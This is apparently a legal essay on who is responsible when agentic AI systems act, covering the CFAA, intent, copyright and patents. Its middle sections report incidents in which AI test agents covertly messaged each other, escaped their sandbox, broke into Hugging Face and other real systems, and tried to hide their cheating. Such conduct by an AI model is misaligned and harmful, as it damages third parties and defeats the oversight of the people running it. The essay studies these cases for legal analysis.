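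Goldman's other comparison supports treating the developer as the actor. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats for popular concerts. On Goldman's reading, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Goldman concludes that a provider of agentic software becomes the legally relevant actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". Courts would have to look for that line case by case, which would be expensive for defendants and produce inconsistent results.

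### If one instruction lasted a week

In the next example, the browser is still on the user's computer, but the task lasts longer. On Monday the lamp maker's manager tells an assistant like Comet's to keep the packing room stocked with tape for a week, at the lowest price it can find. At three o'clock on Saturday morning, the assistant compares six shops, picks Amazon, logs in to the company's account and orders forty rolls.

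The traffic still comes from the lamp maker's computer, so by that test the lamp maker entered Amazon, even though its whole staff was asleep. That isn't absurd, since someone who sets a sprinkler to start at five in the morning waters the lawn even while in bed. But the sprinkler's owner chose the lawn and the hour, whereas the manager chose neither the shop nor the day and may not have known that Amazon sold packing tape.

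The Ninth Circuit's description of the user fits this case much less well. Smith wrote about a user who directs the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com and enters the site with its help to carry out "specific acts". On Saturday the developer's servers supplied almost all of the specifics. The panel left open whether a developer could exercise enough control to gain entry itself, and such control seems likely during a long run. But the length of the run would not be enough to establish it. If the manager had named Amazon, the brand and the quantity on Monday, an order on Saturday would be as much the manager's doing as one placed within a minute.

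Permission can also change during the run. Amazon might post a notice on Wednesday banning AI assistants, which the software reads on Saturday but the manager never sees. Whether the lamp maker then *intentionally* enters without authorization depends on whose knowledge counts, which is a question for the law on criminal intent.

The answer can also differ from one legal rule to another. The lamp maker probably owes the price of the tape, whoever "accessed" the server, because it gave the assistant its account and let the assistant buy. A court could find that the developer entered Amazon's computers and that the lamp maker bought the goods without contradicting itself, because access and purchase are separate legal questions.

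### Companies held to their software's words and decisions

Perplexity has so far escaped liability under the CFAA because the software counted as its customer's tool. In other disputes, the same premise makes the company that runs the software responsible. The simplest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and applied, and Air Canada refused to pay.

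Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called Air Canada's defence that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" a remarkable submission, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Attribution was easy because the software gave the public information on behalf of the company that had deployed it, and no customer was directing it on the company's behalf. Moffatt still had to show fault, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a purchasing system that writes to suppliers from a company's email address.

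In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the tools and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. American employment law applies to employers and also to their agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed with his claim that Workday was such an agent.

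The alleged agent is Workday, not its software, but what the software did is evidence of what the employers had handed over. Workday argued that it merely supplied tools. Lin answered that, on Mobley's account, the tools took part in deciding who would advance, a job employers traditionally do themselves, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She thought that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut the laws against discrimination. Lin was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

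*Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* are legally consistent because they apply different statutes, one covering an employer's agents and the other covering whoever enters a computer. But Workday may be liable because its software does more than follow its customers' instructions, while Perplexity avoided an injunction partly because its software was following its users' instructions. Both descriptions could be true of the same product. The lamp maker's assistant, for example, follows the manager's instruction to buy tape but decides on its own which sellers to reject.

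California has dealt with Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law creates no new liability, and the person suing must still prove every element of the claim. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

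That last possibility limits what the statute can do. If the purchasing system wrongly tells other buyers that a supplier is insolvent, the lamp maker cannot blame the software, but it can still blame the developer for training the system badly. The developer can in turn blame the lamp maker for letting the system send emails without anyone there reading them. AB 316 would also not bar Perplexity's winning argument, because Perplexity blamed its users and not the Assistant. The statute ensures that some person must answer the claim, but a court still needs other law to decide which one.

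### Does talk of machine agency hide people?

Before any of these disputes arose, the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argued in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) that talk of autonomous machines misleads in two ways. It encourages people to credit software with something like human autonomy, and it produces "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to notice the people who design a system, put it to use and keep it running. Air Canada's defence that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" is a good example, because it overlooked the decision by someone at the airline to put the chatbot on the website.

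In *AI, agency and responsibility* (2019), Johnson and Verdicchio discuss the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions only then. The fraud could not have worked without the software, but the software could not be responsible for it. They propose a "triadic" account, in which users, designers and the artefact all help cause the result, but only the people contribute intentions.

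This account requires more of a court than calling software a tool. In Comet's case, a court would have to consider the user, Perplexity and what the Assistant did between them. If it considered only the user, because tools have users, it would overlook the designer, which is the mistake Johnson and Verdicchio warn against.

Chan and colleagues defend the word "agency" on similar grounds. They argue that if nobody may say that software acts, it becomes harder to say what people have handed over to it. A developer that calls its product a mere tool implies that a person decided each result, even though it built the product so that no person has to. People can be responsible for the decision to build it that way.

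The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Johnson and Verdicchio object to treating software as responsible, which Chan and colleagues do not do. The older argument is also harder to make now than the Volkswagen case suggests. Engineers wrote the rule that cut emissions during tests, so an investigator could trace the software's behaviour back to someone's plan. When the purchasing system drops the supplier with the lapsed certificate, an investigator will find people who chose the model, the tools and the limits, but no one who decided to drop that supplier.

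### When the user's tool becomes a fiction

The tool view works best when the user has specified most of what happens. Someone who asks Comet to buy a named product from a named shop has made every important decision, and the clicks needed to complete the purchase matter little. The view also keeps the law from assigning responsibility to something that has no money and cannot appear in court. It gave the right result in *Moffatt*, and in Perplexity's case it spared the users of an ordinary consumer product from suspicion of hacking.

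The comparison to a tool fits less well as the software chooses more of the steps and the developer takes a larger part in choosing them. The maker of a hammer has no influence over where each blow lands, but Perplexity's servers work out each step while the Assistant is shopping. Saying that the user alone is using the tool leaves out half of the process that the Ninth Circuit itself described.

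A legal fiction can still be a good rule. The law treats a contract signed by an employee as signed by the company, and this misleads nobody. Similarly, a rule that binds deployers to their systems' orders gives them a reason to set spending limits. It assigns the cost of the forty rolls of tape whether or not anyone at the company knew about them.

The fiction does harm when a court treats it as a fact about the person. If the user "accessed" Amazon, the next question is whether the user had authorization, and Amazon has announced that it gives none to shoppers who bring an unapproved assistant. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. One reason the Ninth Circuit gave for ruling in Perplexity's favour was that Congress probably did not want those users to face prosecution. Yet its conclusion treats the user as the only person who accessed Amazon.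 A shopper who watched the Assistant fill the basket could at least have seen a notice banning it, but the manager who gave one instruction on Monday would have to answer for a visit they didn't know about to a shop they didn't choose.

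## Intention and knowledge when no person chose the act

Even when a court attributes an act to someone, many offences and some civil wrongs depend on what that person wanted or knew. The lamp maker, for example, is unlikely to have committed a crime when its assistant bought tape on Amazon, because the CFAA requires intention and the manager never saw the notice banning AI assistants.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the basic reason intention matters in law in 1881, when he wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". People who cause harm on purpose deserve more blame than those who cause it by accident, and nobody could live normally if every accident might lead to prison. Some civil claims also depend on what a person knew or intended. A seller who repeats a false figure in good faith, for example, has not committed fraud.

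American lawyers usually grade states of mind as the American Law Institute did in its Model Penal Code of 1962. Suppose the purchasing system finds a supplier's staff password in an old email and uses it to read the prices that other customers pay. The manager's state of mind could be any of these:

- Intention: the manager wanted the system to enter the supplier's account.
- Knowledge: the manager had no particular wish for that, but was practically certain it would happen.
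- Recklessness: the manager had seen the system try a stranger's password last week, realised it might do so again and let it run without good reason.
- Negligence: the manager never thought about passwords, though a reasonable manager would have.

A reckless person, unlike a negligent one, is aware of the risk. Courts treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid finding out.

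### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agentic system had to break into a target inside the test and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The systems were supposed to have no internet access, and they ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

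Systems working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate, but they began leaving one another messages in an internal service meant for distributing software. They also used the service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions, and broke into it between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

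METR and Redwood Research investigated the systems' behaviour. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 systems, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter also said that the systems spent days trying to hide their cheating.

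Much of this effort did not even help the systems cheat. Most of them already had the hidden text, but they had read about the test online and expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a tendency to cheat for higher scores, which training had reinforced, along with persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other systems' goals.

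### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three break-ins found among 141,006 test runs, and in September Anthropic disclosed another from January. In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to find hidden text on a machine belonging to a fictional target. Anthropic told the model that there was no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. But the internet connection was open because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed.

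- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, its reasoning text eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
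- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that assessment and found "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. "Recklessness" here describes a model's behaviour, whereas recklessness in law requires a person who was aware of the risk.

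Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* lists METR as a subject of the investigation, but Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), relaying CBS News, mentions it only among the organisations the FTC planned to ask for information. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

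A few days before the confirmation, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" That is a good answer to a company that blames its software, but it fits the break-ins less well because nobody had told the software to enter Hugging Face. The FTC may not need to show that anyone gave that instruction, since a business practice can be unfair or deceptive even if nobody intended harm.

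OpenAI also faces two lawsuits in California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued on 29 September under the state's computer crime law. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit alleging that OpenAI's products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that this lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

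### Who "intentionally accesses" the computer?

On the Ninth Circuit's reading of "access", only a person can commit the offence, so the model cannot be the offender, even though it worked out how to get in. Before the break-in went further, one of OpenAI's systems wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Those words would be strong evidence of guilt if they appeared in an employee's notes.

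The tester who started the run wanted a break-in, but only into a target set up for the purpose. Criminal law can transfer an intention from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. But the intention transferred must be a guilty one, and a tester with permission to attack the target had none. The reporter Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that the Justice Department requires its prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the present law.

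A prosecutor would need to prove that someone intended the access, as an older case shows. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he expected, crashing many machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the hacking law of the time required intent only for the access, not for the damage. OpenAI's testers, unlike Morris, apparently did not want their system to enter other people's computers.

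The developer is a company, so its intentions have to come from its people. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at the Senate hearing on 30 September that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

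If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face, each would have had their own intention, and OpenAI could have been guilty through any of them. The software that broke in had no intention that the statute recognises. Ohm told the senators that criminal laws that depend on human intent fit autonomous systems badly. He urged them to consider strict liability when these systems cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The break-in might fall outside even that proposal, because it injured nobody and Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure.

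A prosecutor might instead try to add up what different employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court accepted that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. Several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of them knew about attacks on Hugging Face while they were happening. Adding up employees' knowledge also does not establish intent.

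### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal assessed the state of mind behind automated trades by looking to the programmer's state of mind when writing the software. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The programmer had set an extremely high fallback price for times when the program lacked data. One night in April 2017, a fault left the exchange without enough market price data, and the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

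Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price. A contract may fail for that reason if the other party knew about the mistake, but no person at B2C2 had known about these trades when they happened. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer had written the software knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and meaning to profit from it. The majority found that he had not, so Quoine had breached the contract by cancelling the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He believed that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

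The majority's method works because the trading program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result. The sale in April followed from a price that a person had chosen earlier, for a reason he could explain in court. An agentic system chooses its steps as it runs. Suppose a supplier means to offer lamp housings at €3.90 but types €0.39, and the purchasing system accepts. No engineer thought about this quote, and the manager asked only for a price below four euros. Under the majority's test, nobody knew of the mistake, so the supplier might have to deliver at a tenth of the price. Mance's question would still have a sensible answer, since any competent buyer would suspect a typing error.

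The method would reveal even less about the break-ins. OpenAI's engineers had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, so they knew in general how it was likely to behave. But none of them had decided that it should attack Hugging Face if it got stuck.

### Holding people to an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards. These standards depend on what a reasonable person would have done, so applying them doesn't require finding an intention. They argue that a company should not owe less care because it replaced a human worker with software.

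Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. To protect free speech, American law lets a public figure win damages for a false statement only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Software has no such state of mind, so this rule, meant to allow human speakers some room for error, could give AI companies complete immunity. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions against false statements.

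A judge could answer the same question about the break-ins by weighing the companies' omissions, without deciding what any model intended. OpenAI says that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

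Ayres and Balkin's objective standard is a good way to allocate the cost of a break-in, but a weaker reason to convict anyone of hacking. A negligent tester may have failed to imagine what the software would do, and criminal law has usually reserved serious punishment for people who were aware of the risk they were taking.

### Recklessness in running the system

Recklessness could support punishment, because it requires someone who was aware of the danger. OpenAI's reports contain some evidence of such awareness. In late May, an internal team saw an agentic system using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that systems had gained administrator-level control of the internal service.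 OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but systems were on the internet again a day later.

The decision to resume is the strongest evidence of recklessness, because whoever approved it may have known that these systems had just broken through their limits. In OpenAI's defence, its staff had made repairs, and the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Inadequate repairs do not necessarily show that the staff ignored the risk of escape. A court would need to know who approved the restart and what that person had read.

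The case against Anthropic is weaker because nobody there knew the connection was open. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts.

Earlier incidents involving an AI system are much better evidence that its developer was reckless than that it acted knowingly. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that developers can no longer plead ignorance, and that after several incidents the next one is "at a minimum knowing". Anthropic's first review gives this argument some support. It found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer who repeated such tests 100,000 times without fixing anything would have a 99% chance of at least one more break-in. The assumption is doubtful, because four of the six runs used the same test. But even being almost certain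 that some break-in will happen is different from knowing that a particular one will. A construction company that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will die, and courts do not treat it as having knowingly killed anyone.

Under the CFAA, however, recklessness alone would not be enough, because the statute punishes people for recklessly causing damage only if they intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Congress would have to create an offence of recklessly causing the unauthorized access itself. Bailey doubts that changing the law would necessarily help, because hacking statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology. But this offence could be neutral, since it could apply equally to someone who recklessly released an ordinary computer worm.

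### The system's own goals as evidence

Agentic systems often produce reasoning text that looks like a record of their intentions. One of OpenAI's systems wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first system treated this as authorisation. Other systems refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

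This text is most useful as evidence about people. If an engineer read it during the run and let the attack continue, a prosecutor could use it to prove what the engineer knew. It is less reliable as evidence about the system. Anthropic says it should not have relied solely on Claude's statements when it made strong claims in July about what Claude believed. It also found that Mythos 5's repeated statements about being in a simulation would have misled one of its newer monitors.

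Experiments offer better evidence of a model's aims than its reasoning text. Anthropic restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the information they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when there were added clues that it was unauthorised. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Results like these suggest what a system pursues and what will deter it. A court could use them to judge whether the developer had trained and tested the model properly, if the developer had kept the model and the records.

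To convict the developer on this evidence, the law would still have to treat the system's goals as the company's own, as it does with an employee's. At OpenAI, some systems attacked Hugging Face and others refused, so it is unclear which systems' goals would count as the company's. Such a rule could also convict a company of an intentional crime even though nobody in it had done anything worse than misjudge a risk.

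### Helpers who do not know the plan

An agentic system can also act through people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers systems that hire workers through online platforms and tell each worker only part of a plan. One such platform, RentAHuman, already lets AI systems hire people for tasks. In February, a system used it to look for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona.

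Suppose the lamp maker's manager asks the purchasing system to find out what a rival pays for housings. The system hires a courier to collect a folder from the rival's reception desk, and the courier assumes the folder belongs to the customer. If a human buyer had set this up, the courier would be what criminal lawyers call an innocent agent, and the buyer would be guilty of theft as if they had taken the folder themselves. Here nobody is guilty of theft, because the courier suspects nothing, the manager asked for something lawful, and the system is not a legal person.

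Krook also discusses a user who orders a team of systems to commit a crime and an anonymous user whose aims are unknown. Both cases are hard to investigate, but they differ from the courier's. The user who orders the crime intends it, however many systems and workers stand in between. The anonymous user may also intend a crime, but investigators would have to find that person and prove the intent.

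Krook proposes strict liability for both users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass a system's safeguards. Strict criminal liability seems harsh on the workers, who may earn a few euros for an errand and have no way to discover its purpose. A recklessness test would be fairer, and it would still catch a courier who was told to wear a false badge and asked no questions. The rival also has a civil remedy in common-law countries, because taking someone else's property can be a tort even if the taker honestly believed they were entitled to it.

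### Which gaps close

The table applies the main American rules to a break-in that nobody at the developer wanted.

| Rule | State of mind required | Could it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intention to enter without authorization | No, unless someone wanted the entry |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intention to enter, and recklessness about damage | No, for lack of an intentional entry |
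| California's computer crime law | Knowledge, but causing the access is enough | Possibly, depending on what staff knew |
| A new offence of recklessly causing access | Awareness of a serious risk | Yes, if someone ignored a known risk |
| Negligence | None, but a lack of reasonable care | Yes, if carelessness caused the harm |
| FTC rule against unfair practices | None | Yes, if consumers suffered substantial injury |

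LASST's case will test the Californian rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. Alleging that OpenAI caused the access avoids the argument over whether software can access anything. LASST also relies on AB 316, the Californian statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. But the statute doesn't establish knowledge, which a plaintiff still has to prove. OpenAI may also point out that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", whereas the systems broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

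Compensation is the smaller problem, because Hugging Face could claim in negligence without proving that anyone intended the attack, though it would still have to show carelessness and a loss that the law compensates. There is a real gap in both the CFAA and the courier's case, because each offence requires a state of mind that no person had. It does not follow that someone should have been convicted of hacking or theft. If the people involved were at worst reckless, an offence of recklessness would describe what they did more accurately.

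The missing intention is more worrying when a user takes advantage of it. A manager who wants the supplier's confidential prices could tell the system to get them "however you can" and then deliberately leave the log unread. The manager is guilty in principle, because wanting the break-in is enough and deliberate ignorance is no defence, but a prosecutor would have to distinguish this manager from one who carelessly gave the same instruction and expected the system to ask the supplier.

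## Whether human and machine contributions can be told apart

When a manager tells an AI system to do a task "however you can" and the system finds a password and uses it to break in, both contribute to the break-in. Many legal rules assume that a court can separate such contributions. Copyright initially belongs to whoever wrote the work, the right to a patent initially belongs to whoever had the idea, and compensation usually comes from whoever caused the loss. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that these rules fail for agentic systems because the user's and the software's contributions become so entangled that nobody can trace either. They want the law to stop relying on where a result came from in such cases.

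### Fluid agency and unmappability

Their main example is a research system such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Suppose the lamp maker's manager asks for a report on the European market for aluminium housings. The manager decides why the company needs the report and what to do with it. The system decides which sources to trust, how to weigh those that disagree and how to arrange the findings. Mukherjee and Chang call this independence about means, in the service of someone else's ends, "fluid agency". It has three properties:

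- It is stochastic, or partly random, so small early differences can lead to very different results. An earlier version of the argument, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025), imagines two researchers who both ask about the efficacy of climate policy. One gets a report full of econometrics because the system came across economics journals, and the other gets one about political feasibility.
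- It is dynamic, meaning that the system reads each message in the light of the whole exchange so far. Praise may lead it to take more initiative, and criticism less.
- It is adaptive, meaning that the system picks up preferences the user never states. A scholar who often asks about comparative constitutional law may find foreign cases in a report that was not supposed to cover them.

The user adapts too, putting ideas and phrases from the system's drafts into the next request. After several rounds, a point in the report might come from the system imitating the user or from the user repeating the system. "Unmappability" means that, in practice, nobody can reliably attribute specific elements of the result to one or the other. On this account, the contributions are easier to tell apart with an ordinary image generator. Its pictures are unpredictable, but the person always writes the prompt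 and picks the result, and the program always draws.

Under the proposed remedy, "functional equivalence", the law would treat human and machine contributions alike in allocating rights and responsibility when reasonable record-keeping leaves their origin uncertain. It would not give the software rights or imply that it is morally equal to people. In 2025 its two proponents wrote that legal frameworks "may need to" take this approach, and by 2026 they were arguing that no other approach would work.

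### Who wrote the report?

American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned an image that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made alone. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Mills reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026).

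When a work mixes human and machine contributions, the U.S. Copyright Office protects only the human part. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered Kristina Kashtanova's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to be its authors, because prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

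On that approach, a competitor in the United States could copy the sentences the system wrote for the lamp maker's report, but not those the manager wrote. The lamp maker could not claim the system's sentences on the ground that it employs the manager, because an employer can own what its staff write only if one of them is an author.

The Copyright Office's approach has been challenged over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen says he entered prompts and revisions in Midjourney at least 624 times and then edited the result. When he refused to exclude the machine-made elements from his claim, the Office refused registration because the work contained inseparable AI-generated material, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen sued, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*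 reports that he compares Midjourney to a camera, while the Office replies that he is claiming expression Midjourney created. The case was still open in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*.

Mukherjee and Chang cite Allen's case as early evidence of "unmappability", the idea that human and machine contributions can't be told apart. But the main dispute in the case is whether hundreds of rounds of prompting amount to authorship, and a perfect record of who did what would not settle that.

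They also argue that if a system absorbs a user's earlier writing and recombines it, the user cannot protect the new version, even though much of the expression was originally the user's. Ankit Sahni's lawsuit bears on this claim. He gave an AI tool his own photograph and asked for it in the style of a Van Gogh painting. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026).

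Functional equivalence would replace the Office's approach with a presumption that the person who directed the work is its author, so the lamp maker would probably own the whole report. An applicant would have to name the presumed author, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the final version. Clear evidence that the system had worked without meaningful human direction would defeat the claim.

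The presumption applies only when nobody can establish the origin, so somebody must first decide whether the origin can be established. The article objects to separate rules for separable and inseparable works because people would dispute the boundary and shape their works to fall on the better side of it. Its own proposal has the same weakness, since a manager who keeps the system's chapters apart may lose them, while one who rewrites a few words in every paragraph may own everything. Requiring good records reduces the temptation to blend the contributions but does not remove it.

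### Who had the idea?

An American patent names as inventor the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act". Building the invention, or describing it well enough in an application, is called reduction to practice and does not make anyone an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the appeals court for patents held that only a natural person can be an inventor. It did not decide how the law treats inventions that a person makes with an AI system's help.

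In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which withdrew guidance from February 2024. The earlier guidance had borrowed a test for whether several people each contributed enough to be joint inventors. The office now says that this test applies only between natural persons, as Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains. The USPTO treats AI as a tool and holds inventions made with it to the same standard as any other, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025). The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) think the emphasis has changed but the law has not, with examiners now instructed to read the same precedents more generously.

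Suppose an engineer asks an agentic system how to stop condensation from ruining lamps. The system proposes an oddly shaped vent, and the engineer builds and tests one. An engineer who stated only the problem probably conceived nothing. But if the engineer had already rejected ten designs and explained why, those explanations might have contributed a great deal to the vent, and it would be much harder to say who performed the "mental part" of the invention.

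Mukherjee and Chang would name the engineer as inventor either way, for directing the search, verifying the result and reducing it to practice. They would also require the engineer to tell the patent office about the system's role and explain how to reproduce the vent. They accept that this would take a change in the statute.

Companies that patent inventions made with AI face some risk in court. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that the US patent office's new guidance doesn't bind judges, who have yet to rule on it, and that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent. The firm advises keeping prompts which show that the software was carrying out a person's instructions, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). A prompt that supplies particular cancer patients' genetic data and asks for genes that meet stated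 conditions is good evidence of this, but a request for every possible treatment isn't unless a person then did some creative selection or testing. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that anyone valuing such inventions should treat uncertain attribution as a separate risk and price it.

Functional equivalence would make these patents safer, but it would also reward naming a desired result or performing routine steps, which present law does not credit. Patent monopolies are justified as an incentive for costly and risky invention, and the article concedes that AI may make some kinds of innovation cheap and predictable. If the engineer typed one sentence and tested the vent in an afternoon, it is hard to see why the public should pay for a monopoly, whoever had the idea.

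### Who caused the loss?

In tort, the argument is that fluid agency weakens two things that usually help a court assign responsibility, the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee harm. The loss may then fall on nobody, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap", or on the nearest person, however little control they had, in what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Mukherjee and Chang add an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a company profits from a system but escapes liability because no one can tell whether the harm came from training data, settings or later adaptation. Their example is a hiring system that gradually begins to discriminate without anyone having chosen that. The example is awkward because they also note that American discrimination law already holds employers liable for tools with a discriminatory effect, even if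 another firm built them.

One proposal for tort law is to stop tracing causes through the software and place liability on those who could control the risk in advance. In safety-critical fields, developers would face strict liability, and deployers would face wider liability than they do now. Companies could reduce their liability by showing that they had tested and monitored the system properly. For common, smaller harms, the proposal includes funds that pay without proof of fault, like the American programme for vaccine injuries.

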